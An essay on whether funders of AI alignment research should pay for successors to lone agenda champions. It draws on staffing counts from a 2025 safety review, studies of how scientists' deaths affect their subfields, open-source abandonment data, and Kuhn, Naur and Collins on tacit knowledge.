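# Should Funders Try to Reduce Key-Person Risk in AI Alignment Research?

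## What key-person risk is and how many alignment agendas carry it

Key-person risk in research is the chance that a line of work stops or loses much of its value because one person leaves it. Most small research groups have some. It matters to funders of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend, because several lines of alignment research have only one or two scientists. Suppose a foundation has money for one more researcher. For about the same salary, it can add that person to an agenda that one scientist runs, so that somebody else learns to run it, or it can start another agenda around a different idea.

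A research agenda here means a connected programme of problems, methods and aims that spans several papers. Its champion is the researcher, usually the originator, whose work and advocacy keep it going. Broadening an agenda means adding people or institutions to it so that it depends less on its champion. New people may join as assistants, who check proofs, run experiments or write up results under the champion's direction, or as successors, who could direct the agenda after the champion leaves. An agenda with five assistants and no successor may be almost as dependent on its champion as one with no staff.

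Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that researchers in a mature science share basic concepts, methods and standards of success. Before a field matures, he argued, rival schools each build from their own foundations. One of his examples is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when nearly every important experimenter had a different view of what electricity was. One would expect a field at this stage to depend on individuals, and opponents of broadening use this as an argument.

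The description fits alignment fairly well. In *My AGI safety research*, Steven Byrnes (2025) writes that practically everyone in the field, himself included, thinks many of the others are pursuing projects that would make matters worse if they succeeded. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) closes with a passage by the theorist Abram Demski, who recalls a decade of partnerships in which people began with a sense of common purpose and then drifted apart over research taste. Demski adds that he and his usual colleagues had lately begun to converge, so these divisions may not be permanent.

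### What a departure can cost

When an agenda loses its key researcher, the work may stop. A newcomer could in principle resume it from the papers, but years may pass before anyone does. Alternatively, colleagues may keep publishing but choose easier problems or lose sight of what the results were for. A funder may find this harder to notice, since papers keep arriving. Some knowledge also becomes unrecoverable, because every researcher has tacit knowledge that they cannot fully put into writing, such as a feel for which approaches will fail or which open problem is worth the next year of work.

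How much of an agenda would be lost without its champion depends partly on how much the champion writes down or records. Byrnes has introduced his agenda in a series of fifteen posts, also issued as a 200-page document, and has published parts of his neuroscience to-do list for readers who might want to take up work he has dropped. A newcomer could learn much of the agenda from this material. But Byrnes also describes setting aside notes on worlds with several competing AI systems, which left him with "much lingering confusion", and says he is not sure he still stands by everything in one of his 2025 posts. Researchers rarely publish doubts like these. In his *Understanding trust project update*, Demski says he recorded most of his project's meetings in the hope of posting videos that explain the agenda, but admits he has been bad at that part of the work.

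As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a champion has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, and the agenda has an 80% chance of collapsing if that happens. The risk of collapse is then 8% a year, or about 34% over five years. A successor who halves the chance of collapse after a departure lowers the five-year risk to about 18%. Broadening doesn't change the chance that the champion leaves, which depends on things like salary, health and job offers. Whether reducing the risk by sixteen percentage points is worth a salary depends on how good the agenda is and what else the money would buy.

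### How many agendas rest on one or two people

Arb Research, a research consultancy, publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities as well as alignment. The 2025 edition covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025. For most agendas, it gives a short description, some of the people working on it, the funders, and an estimate of staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time staff count as one.

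Brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety has one listed researcher, Byrnes, with 1 to 5 FTEs and one listed funder, the Astera Institute. Byrnes expects that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent the human cortex's learning algorithm, and he studies how to give a system built that way good motives. Tiling agents, the study of how an AI system that modifies itself could keep its goals intact, also has one listed researcher, Demski, with 1 to 10 FTEs. The learning-theoretic agenda has three listed researchers (Vanessa Kosoy, Gergely Szücs and a researcher who writes as Diffractor) and 3 FTEs. Its aim is a mathematical theory of agents precise enough to define what it means for two of them to be aligned.

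For comparison, Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 FTEs work on reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithms a neural network has learned. It estimates that 50 to 100 work on sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. If a leading figure left either agenda, dozens of people would still know the methods.

The review has 74 agendas, excluding its entries for whole companies. Each agenda has a list of names, and this count treats an organisation on the list the same as a person. Three agendas list one name and four list two, for a total of seven. Including agendas with three names raises the total to twelve. One agenda lists no names and is left out of these totals.

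| Agenda | What it studies | Names listed | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | Motives for AI that learns as the brain does | Steven Byrnes | 1–5 |
| Tiling agents | Keeping goals intact through self-modification | Abram Demski | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility | Obstacles to AI that reliably accepts correction | Jeremy Gillen | 1–10 |
| Scientist AI | Powerful AI that models the world but does not act as an agent | Yoshua Bengio, Younesse Kaddar | 1–10 |
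| Human inductive biases | Connections between human and machine learning | Lukas Muttenthaler, Quentin Delfosse | 4 |
| Steganography tests | Whether models can hide information in their written reasoning | Antonio Norelli, Michael Bronstein | 1–10 |
| Model specs and constitutions | Written values and rules for models to follow | Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith | No estimate |

Losing the named people would set back only some of these agendas. Anthropic and OpenAI both fund work on model specs from their own budgets, and several teams contributed to the eleven outputs in that entry. The steganography papers come from at least three groups besides the two named researchers. "Other corrigibility" is a leftover category that includes work by cryptographers who probably don't see themselves as sharing an agenda with Gillen. Brain-like AGI safety and tiling agents look like the clear cases of key-person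 risk, because one person now sets the direction of each.

Even these two have had more help than a single name suggests. Byrnes thanks a coworker, Seth Herd, for catching a critical mistake that led Byrnes to rethink and rewrite two posts. Herd is not in the agenda's list of names, although one of his articles is among its outputs. Demski drafted his paper *Understanding Trust* in 2024, and two of his four mentees from the spring of 2025, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became coauthors. Coauthorship shows that other people can contribute to the agenda, but it is weaker evidence that any of them could direct it.

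More agendas appear to be at risk when judged by staff estimates than by the names listed. Of the 63 agendas with an estimate of full-time-equivalent staff, 18 have an upper estimate of ten or fewer. Between two and 18 agendas could plausibly suffer badly if one person left. The true number depends on working relationships that no public list describes.

A count by organisation gives a similar picture. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical field has about 600 FTEs in 67 active organisations. Ten of the technical entries have only one or two FTEs, including Byrnes with one and CORAL, Kosoy's organisation, with two. Another of the ten is ARIA, which is mainly a funder. The ten have about fifteen FTEs in total, or one in forty of the technical workforce. Adding one more person to each would therefore be a small expense for the field, even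 though it would change each agenda a lot.

### How far to trust the figures

The review's staffing estimates are of limited use for judging key-person risk in a particular agenda. A range of 1 to 10 FTEs could mean a lone researcher or a laboratory of ten. The Arb team spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They warn on the review's *Methodology* page that a researcher's absence is not strong evidence about their relevance. Two of the interpretability entries list the same ten names, which suggests that the team did not compile the lists with staffing questions in mind.

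A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda, also pointed out errors in the review's entry on the company. Three outputs had invented titles, although the links led to real work, and one listed critique did not exist. The commenter suspected a language model. Arb Research had used language models to extract and pre-sort material before checking it by hand, and has since corrected the titles. The errors did not affect names or FTEs, but they show that the checks missed invented details in at least one entry.

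A bigger problem for counting key-person risk is that the team deliberately organized the 2025 agendas more by type of solution, describing them as "less charisma-based" than those of earlier years. This suits newcomers who want to know what methods exist, but it spreads one person's work over several headings and puts unrelated people under the same one. John Wentworth, for instance, appears under both natural abstractions, which concerns the concepts that different minds share, and formal theories of how powerful AI will behave. Each entry has at least five names, so neither is in the count above, yet his departure would affect both. Demski also appears under agent foundations, the broader mathematical study of what agents are, as one of eight people.

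The size of the field is uncertain too. McAleese estimated each organisation's staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. One reader of the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought dozens of organisations were missing, and another inferred from past revisions that the total might be too low by 50 to 100%. The total also depends on what counts as alignment work. Arb counts more than 500 FTEs working "in some sense" on iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models by company training teams. That number alone is equal to most of McAleese's count for the entire technical field. Both sources put growth at around 20% a year, so the totals for late 2026 are probably higher, but it is unclear whether new entrants have joined the small agendas.

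### Who pays for the small agendas

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, appears on more of the review's lists than any other foundation, and it also paid for the review. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds projects on subjects such as overseeing AI systems with superhuman capabilities. Some of this money goes to large teams. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of a single safety laboratory.

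ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious and risky research, runs programmes seeking a capability that "changes the perception of what's possible or valuable" (ARIA, *Scaling Trust*). The UK AI Security Institute, another public body, leads the Alignment Project, which Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, describes as an international coalition of governments, research organisations and philanthropists. The Astera Institute, founded by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has supported Byrnes since August 2022, and he was still publishing as a research fellow there in August 2026. Manifund, a platform through which donors back individual projects, asked Demski for the update on his 2025 funding, though the review lists no funder for tiling agents.

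The learning-theoretic agenda has four listed funders for its three people. Brain-like AGI safety has one funder, Astera, and one champion, Byrnes, so a decision by Astera could end it as easily as a decision by Byrnes. Adding a second researcher on the same grant would not reduce the risk of losing the funder.

### The arguments over paying for a second person

The argument from dilution is that an agenda can lose quality or direction as more people join it. In a field without shared methods, the champion's sense of the problem may be the most valuable thing the agenda has, and newcomers who lack it may pull the work towards what they already know how to do. Training them also takes the champion's time. On this view, dependence on one person is a normal stage, and a funder should let the champion work until there are results that others want to build on.

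According to the selection argument, an agenda that nobody continues after its champion has gone is shown to be less promising. Researchers are free to take up any published idea, so if none of them chooses this one, that is evidence against it. A funder who pays to keep the agenda going would then be overriding the judgement of the people best able to assess it.

Arguments about portfolios and succession count against both. Byrnes makes the portfolio argument for his own agenda. He argues that nobody yet knows what form AGI will take, so researchers should prepare for different kinds, and that far fewer people work on the brain-like kind than on language models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines defence in depth, the practice of stacking several safety techniques so that some can fail without disaster, and points out that its success depends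 on how far the techniques fail under the same circumstances. The same reasoning applies to agendas. A small agenda that rests on unusual assumptions can be worth more to the portfolio than its size suggests, and losing it would do more harm.

The case for adding a second person to an existing agenda, rather than a first person to a new one, depends, however, on the succession argument. Diversification alone is not enough, since either choice could widen the range of agendas that survive. Years of work have gone into an existing agenda, and much of the resulting knowledge is tacit, so a successor can learn it from the champion only while the champion is still there to teach it.

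## What happens to research when a leading scientist is suddenly lost

A successor is worth paying for only if an agenda suffers when its champion leaves. Alignment agendas are too few and too young to show how often that happens, but economists have studied a similar question in the life sciences by looking at deaths. Deaths provide a better test than job changes, since a scientist may change jobs because the work has stalled, and the stall could also explain any later decline. The timing of a death, especially a sudden one, is usually unrelated to how the research is going.

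### How economists measured the effect of a death

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) starts with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession in the United States. They qualified through their grants, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died while still publishing or holding grants. The median age at death was 61, and 41% of the deaths were sudden.

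The economists wanted to define subfields without relying on who worked with or cited whom. They took each paper from a star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the place that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. An algorithm in PubMed, a database of medical research, then used keywords, titles and abstracts to find the papers closest to it in subject. Each cluster counts as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, was last author on twelve papers in his final five years, so he has twelve subfields. One of them starts from a 1998 *Science* article on yeast and contains 72 related papers.

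This procedure gave 3,076 subfields for the 452 stars. The subfields are narrow enough that half of the pairs belonging to the same star have no papers in common. An alignment agenda would probably cover more than one subfield.

For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 control subfields around 5,809 stars who were still alive. Each control starts from a paper by a living star whose age is within five years of the dead star's. That paper appeared in the same journal and year as the dead star's paper and has a similar number of authors and citations. One control for Herskowitz's yeast article is a *Science* paper on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson.

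The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders publish five papers a year in a star's subfield before the death and 4.4 a year afterwards, while in the control subfields the figure drops from five to four. Both have declined, as research topics tend to do, but the star's subfield has declined by 0.4 papers less, and that difference is the estimated effect of the death. In the real data, publishing in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then fell, but less steeply where a star had died. A "rise" in these results therefore means more papers than expected from the trend in the control subfields, and the subfield itself may still have been shrinking.

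The comparison is fair only if both groups would have followed the same path had the star lived. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the death, and the main results held for both sudden and expected deaths.

### Collaborators published less and outsiders published more

After a star died, papers by the star's former coauthors fell by 20.7% relative to the controls, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also fell for former coauthors and rose for everyone else.

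| Group | Change in papers | Change in NIH grants |
|---|---|---|
| Former collaborators of the star | −20.7% | −23.3% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +11.6% |
| All authors | +5.2% (imprecise) | +4.7% (imprecise) |

Former collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so the fall in their output affects the total less than the smaller percentage rise among outsiders. Weighting the two changes by their shares gives a net gain of about 5%, which agrees with the estimate for all authors. The standard error of that estimate is large enough that the true change could be anywhere from a 1% fall to an 11% rise, so the safest conclusion is that the death did not shrink the rest of the subfield. Both changes grew with time, and by the fifth year the outsiders' extra papers fully made up for the ones that collaborators no longer wrote.

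The gain was modest in absolute terms. Outsiders published about 3.3 papers a year in the average subfield, so an 8.6% rise is one extra paper every three or four years. The average star had about seven subfields, so the total was roughly two extra papers a year per death.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though they were not necessarily beginners. The economists were surprised that the star's rivals within the subfield did not take over. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions and brought in ideas from elsewhere. The number of outsiders' papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited some of its work did not rise.

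Other scientists cited many of the new papers heavily. Outsiders published 38% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1% of biomedical articles from their year, and 26% more that ranked in the next 4%. The number in the least-cited quarter did not increase. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, but this pattern suggests that the newcomers were not just opportunists filling a gap with weak work.

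Azoulay and colleagues infer that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to keep outsiders away. Few of the stars had any formal power to exclude them. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH grant review panels, and three more edited journals. After the deaths, outsiders' papers rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more cited half of stars, against 4% for the less cited half.

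The star's remaining collaborators sometimes seem to have made it harder for outsiders to enter the subfield. In the subfields of the more eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% where few of the star's collaborators had recently sat on NIH panels, but did not rise where more of them had. Entry was also weaker where collaborators held a larger share of the subfield's grants, and where researchers mostly cited or published with one another. These are correlations, and several of the differences are too small to rule out chance.

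The evidence on review panels supports a rule that a leading scientist's colleagues should not decide who else gets money. One could go further and argue from the findings above against protecting the scientist's collaborators at all, since paying them to carry on might keep out people with better ideas. But a funder can follow the narrower rule and still pay for a successor.

The result falls short as an argument against succession, though, because it measures how much people publish on a subfield's topic, whatever their approach. Outsiders' papers that cited the dead star's work rose by about 8%, and those that did not cite it rose by about 16%. Some newcomers built on the star's work, but the growth leaned towards other approaches. This would suit a funder who cares about the problem, but less so one who thinks the star's particular approach is the valuable part, since the people most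 familiar with that approach were publishing a fifth less.

The newcomers' total output did not rise after the star's death, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would otherwise have done on other subjects. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) suggest only that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", and stress that they are not calling stars bad for science overall.

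### What the people left behind lose

An earlier study suggests that collaborators did not make up for this fall by moving to other topics. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed 5,267 coauthors of 112 stars who had died suddenly. They counted everything the coauthors published, giving more weight to papers in journals with more citations. The coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% compared with that of similar scientists whose star collaborator had lived, and it never recovered.

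The decline took three to four years to become statistically clear. The authors suggest that a star's last ideas take time to run out, and that the loss may not have an effect until the next grant application, since NIH grants last three to five years. A funder who checked on an agenda a year after it lost its champion might see nothing wrong.

*Superstar Extinction* concludes that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas that nobody else could replace. The decline was greatest among those whose research topics were closest to the star's. The paper's text puts the decline for this group at 12.2%, but the coefficients in its regression table imply a fall of about 17% for this group and about 6% for the rest. Most coauthors had not lost a partner on a current project, because on average they had last published with the star nine years earlier. They don't seem to have lost access to money either,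 since coauthors of stars with links to NIH panels did no worse than others, and neither did the stars' former trainees.

This complicates succession planning, because the natural successor is someone who already works on the champion's problems, and such people lost the most when the champion died. A funder choosing a successor should therefore look for evidence that the candidate produces ideas without the champion, not only that the two work well together.

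Working partnerships raise inventors' earnings and output. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors with the co-inventors of similar people who had not died. Eight years after the death, the survivors were earning 4% less than they would have otherwise, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. Few of the inventors who died were stars, so the harm from losing a collaborator extends well beyond the scientific elite.

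The death did not harm inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the deceased, or those linked to the deceased only through a shared co-inventor. Seniority also mattered. Co-inventors lost more when the partner who died had been a higher earner, and suffered no clear loss when the partner had earned less than they did.

Most of the damage was to joint work. The surviving partners' patents fell by about 9% on average in the years after the death, but the patents they made without the dead partner fell by only about 3%. An employee who works only with an agenda's lead researcher may therefore make the agenda look bigger without making it much less vulnerable to losing that researcher. Someone who already runs part of the programme alone would keep more of their output if the lead researcher left.

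Jaravel and colleagues also asked whether the value of a partnership comes from finding the right person or from working together. If it comes from finding the right person, survivors should recover faster in places with many inventors in the same specialty, where a suitable replacement is easier to meet. Survivors in such places did find new co-inventors sooner, but their losses were just as large. The losses also roughly doubled when the partnership had begun four years earlier. Long partnerships may differ in other ways, but this comparison suggests that partners become more valuable to each other by working together.

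If the same is true of research agendas, a funder can't wait for the champion to resign and then hire a replacement, because some of what the successor needs, including tacit knowledge, takes years of shared work to acquire. But the inventor study measures what happened to people and does not record whether anyone finished the dead inventors' projects.

### Who takes over abandoned software

Open-source software offers more direct evidence on whether work continues, because projects publicly record who changed each file and when. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It estimated each project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. Developers counted as essential if together they were the main authors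 of at least half the files. The truck factor was one in 57% of projects and two in another 25%, so dependence on one or two people is as common in popular software as in the small alignment agendas.

At some point, 315 of the projects (16%) lost all their main developers. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new person took on enough of the code to count as a main developer. One new person was enough in 86% of the surviving projects. The rescue happened within a year of the loss in 64% of them and during the second year in another 23%.

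In 52% of the surviving projects, all the new leaders had contributed before the loss, which supports having a potential successor in place. In another 41%, all the new leaders were newcomers, which shows that an agenda can survive without a potential successor, at least when anyone can download the work and run it.

Less popular projects fared worse. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects chosen with much looser criteria. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those survived. In 96% of the recoveries, a single new developer revived the project.

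Popularity probably explains only part of the gap between 16% and 90%. Avelino and colleagues count a developer as gone only if the project's latest change came at least a year after that developer's last one. A project that received no more changes after its only developer left would not be among their 315. This excludes some of the clearest failures, so 41% is probably too high even for popular software.

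The two teams also disagree about which projects survive. In the smaller sample, surviving projects were younger than failed ones (a median of three years versus four) and had fewer contributors, while in the larger sample they were older and had more contributors. A funder therefore should not put much weight on an agenda's age or number of contributors.

These rates can replace the invented 80% chance of collapse in the earlier example. With the software figures, the chance of collapse would be 59% or 73%, and the risk over five years would be 26% or 32% instead of 34%. A successor who halved the chance of collapse would remove 12 to 15 percentage points of risk, slightly less than the 16 in the example.

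Avelino and colleagues also surveyed the people who had taken over, and 33 replied. The most common motive, given by 53%, was that they were using the software themselves. Only 16% said they had wanted to stop the project from ending. When asked what had helped, 41% mentioned friendly and active owners or members. The obstacles they named included lack of time (26%) and lack of access to the main repository (19%), in several cases because the previous maintainers had disappeared.

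A company that relies on abandoned software has a reason to pay someone to fix it, but alignment agendas have few users like this. No product stops working if research on tiling agents ends. The people with the most reason to rescue an alignment agenda are other researchers who need its results, and an early-stage theory may have no such researchers. The survival rate for alignment agendas could therefore be lower than 27%.

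### Whether the findings carry over to alignment

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. They note that the life sciences seldom have the very small teams found in pure mathematics. Several theoretical alignment agendas also have very small teams. The median subfield in the study's sample already had 58 papers when the star died, and the average star had received $16.6 million in NIH grants, enough to train many people who could continue the work.

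The study's counting method makes the comparison harder still. The study excluded the star's own papers from every subfield so that their absence would not register as a decline. This was sensible where other people wrote dozens of papers, but in an agenda with one researcher, that person's papers are most of the work. If a funder applied the same method to brain-like AGI safety and removed everything Byrnes had written, little would be left to measure.

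The balance between insiders and outsiders would also differ in alignment. The 8.6% rise is a proportion of what outsiders were already publishing, so it implies no increase where they publish nothing. Even if both percentages held in alignment, the net effect would be negative if the champion's collaborators wrote more than about 29% of the papers by other people. Collaborators wrote 11% in the life sciences, but their share is likely to be far higher in an agenda with three researchers.

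Outsiders would also have to come from a much smaller population. American medical schools and academic medical centres had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, while the technical alignment field has roughly 600 FTEs. If newcomers to an alignment agenda came from another small agenda, as the life scientists came from other subfields, they could reduce key-person risk in the agenda they joined but create it in the one they left. Machine learning researchers from outside the field are a larger pool, but they would first have to decide the problem was worth their time.

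Biologists in these subfields also broadly agreed on what counted as good work, so when newcomers brought ideas from a neighbouring topic, existing researchers could judge the results. In a pre-paradigmatic field, an outsider may not accept the agenda's premises at all. Azoulay and colleagues raise two possibilities that they did not test. A leader's control might help a new field by letting researchers build on shared assumptions and methods, and fields where people work alone or in very small groups may evolve "in a more frictionless manner". The second possibility could mean that a lone champion deters nobody, in which case no outsiders would be waiting for the champion to leave.

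The finding about outsiders is therefore a weak reason not to fund a successor for an agenda with one or two researchers. It applies better to large areas such as reverse engineering, where newcomers can publish without a leader's approval. The open-source studies cover teams closer in size to these small agendas, but software is easier to take over than a half-finished theory.

Evidence from deaths may also overstate how much help is lost when a champion leaves, because one who takes another job can still answer questions, comment on drafts and explain why an approach failed. The stars who died could do none of this, and 41% of them had no warning. But a living champion's help is useful only if someone is there to ask for it.

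## Why adding people may weaken an originator's agenda

The studies of deaths and abandoned software concern what an agenda loses once its champion has gone. Adding a second person could also do harm before then, while the champion is still at work. The argument from dilution has four premises:

1. Young fields advance through rival schools, each built around one person's ideas.
2. The originator's judgement about what to try next is largely tacit, so other people cannot get it from the papers.
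3. Newcomers pull the work towards questions that are easy to state and easy to publish.
4. Teaching and supervising newcomers takes the originator away from research.

If all four claims are true, a funder who adds people to a young agenda will probably get more papers but less progress. Historical and sociological case studies support the claims about schools and tacit judgement fairly well. There is much less evidence for the claims about newcomers and supervision.

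### Rival schools and the people who lead them

The historical evidence comes from Kuhn's *The Route to Normal Science* (1962), a chapter of the book from which alignment researchers took the term "pre-paradigmatic". Before Newton, one school of optics held that light was particles coming from objects, another that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third that the eye sent something out. Each school concentrated on the observations it could explain best and left the rest for later. Writers on optics argued with the other schools as much as they studied light.

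In the early study of electricity, one school believed that electricity was a fluid. Its members therefore focused on conduction and had trouble explaining many cases of attraction and repulsion. But the belief also led several of them to try bottling the fluid, which produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Kuhn doubts that anyone experimenting at random would have found it. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar became the best argument for his theory, even though the theory could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

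The discovery of the Leyden jar is good support for leaving an originator alone. It came from stubbornly pursuing a one-sided idea, and a more balanced programme might have missed it. A newcomer who had persuaded the fluid theorists to give equal time to repulsion could have delayed the jar by years. Kuhn also says that the early schools usually disappear because one of them wins, which offers little support for blending several agendas into one.

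But the same history is a poor argument against having successors. At least two people developed the Leyden jar independently, and Kuhn credits the winning theory to Franklin and "his immediate successors". More than one person can understand a school's central idea even if the school is small, opinionated and hostile to compromise.

The fact that young fields normally depend on individuals does not show that this is best. Kuhn describes the combined result of early optics research as "something less than science", and he thinks electrical research became more effective once most researchers had accepted one theory and stopped arguing over fundamentals. The rival schools of optics lasted from antiquity until the end of the seventeenth century, and alignment researchers who expect very capable AI within a few years cannot wait that long for the best school to win.

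A successor protects an agenda against the loss of its originator, but can do little for a theory that other researchers have rejected. Jean-Antoine Nollet was the most influential electrical researcher in continental Europe in the mid-eighteenth century, but according to Franklin, he lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

### Whether alignment is still at this stage

Readers of the Alignment Forum, a website that publishes much of the field's theoretical work, have complained that they need to know who wrote a post before they can tell how to read it. In complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to compute, a trained reader can recognize what type of result a new one is without knowing who proved it. Alignment readers have usually had to rely on the name of the author or laboratory. This fits the picture of schools built around individuals.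 It also suggests that adding people to an agenda has a benefit even if nobody leaves, because a second person who can explain the agenda in different words makes it easier for outsiders to judge.

Some alignment researchers reject the label "pre-paradigmatic". They point out that the term is common on a few forums linked to effective altruism and the rationalist community, but rare elsewhere. They say that plenty of alignment work designs mechanisms within existing frameworks. Research on biased training data and on the internal workings of neural networks, for instance, uses methods common in machine learning. They also argue that if funders say they want to support pre-paradigmatic research, the researchers they fund have a reason never to move beyond it.

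The critics are probably right about the larger agendas but wrong about the smallest ones. Reverse engineering has standard methods and more than a hundred researchers, so a funder should not excuse dependence on one person there because the field is young. Tiling agents and brain-like AGI safety have no standard methods, and Kuhn's description fits them much better.

Alignment researchers also disagree about how a young field should mature. John Wentworth has advised researchers to put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, tools and strategy, because the field has to discuss these things before it can share them. Others reply that, in their reading of Kuhn, a field gets a paradigm when one school solves problems that its rivals already consider important, not when discussion leads everyone to accept an average of the competing views. They conclude that researchers should identify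 those problems and work on them with their own methods.

Franklin's success with the Leyden jar supports the second view. But electrical researchers could experiment on the jar itself, whereas the AI systems that most concern alignment researchers do not exist yet. Researchers also disagree about how much experiments on today's models can reveal about those systems. An agenda focused on future systems may therefore have no decisive result for years. Until then, its champion has to rely at least partly on explaining it, which a second person can help do.

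Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide some evidence on how far explanation helps. In *TASTE*, they asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals for empirical projects. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair an estimated 53% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers said they held strongly.

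Researchers were always compared with the pair they had not spoken to, so the increase does not simply mean that two people persuaded each other. Part of the increase comes from counting only the confident judgements, and some of the early disagreement arose because a researcher had misread a proposal. Even so, a champion who hires a capable researcher should expect to disagree with them often about what to do next, at least until the two have talked a good deal.

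Demski's partnerships provide similar evidence, since they drifted apart for years before he and his usual colleagues began to converge. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that a funder should not assume a champion and a new colleague who agree early on will still agree later.

### What an originator cannot write down

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave the best-known account of how a technical project can depend on what its makers know. He argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, and that the program and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of a program can change it sensibly, explain why each part is as it is, and answer questions nobody had thought to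 ask when the program was written.

His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group had written a compiler that worked very well, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated program and extensive design notes, and could ask the original programmers for advice. In several major cases, they still proposed patches that would have ruined the design, even though the notes discussed at length the features that made these patches unnecessary. The original programmers saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure.

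Other programmers took over the new compiler without help from the original group. About ten years later, the old structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

The compiler story could support worries about dilution, but it is a better argument for training people before the originator leaves than for keeping them away. The newcomers were competent and motivated and had excellent documents, yet they still would have damaged the design. The result was good while they could consult the originators, and the lasting damage came after that contact ended.

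Naur held that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if the program keeps running and producing useful results. In his view, a new programmer can learn the theory only by working closely with people who already have it, much as a student learns an instrument under supervision. He thought rebuilding the theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible", and advised new teams to solve the problem afresh instead of trying to revive a dead program.

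Naur based this on his own experience and what colleagues had told him, and "strictly impossible" is probably too strong. Newcomers alone have revived popular open-source projects that had lost all their main developers. Naur could answer that these newcomers had built a different theory around the old code. That difference hardly matters to someone who only wants the software to work, but it matters more in theoretical alignment research, where the understanding is most of what the funder has paid for.

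The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar dependence on personal contact among physicists. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied the spread of a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it, and one visit was often not enough. Yet a person who had already built the simpler version of the laser could make another in a few days.

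Part of the explanation was a detail missing from the published diagrams. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its resistance to changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory had seen the capacitor held close to the electrode in a metal frame, and they copied the arrangement.

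But tacit knowledge does not explain all the failures, because the laboratories were competing and some held information back on purpose. A member of the laboratory that invented the laser told Collins that its articles always included enough to prove it had done the work, but never enough for others to repeat it. A champion who wants the agenda to survive has no reason to be so secretive, and could probably pass on more in writing than these physicists did.

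Some of what the originators believed was also wrong. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one recipient found impossible. But another British laboratory had filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000. Some of an originator's judgement will turn out to be mistaken, and newcomers who do things differently are the most likely to discover this.

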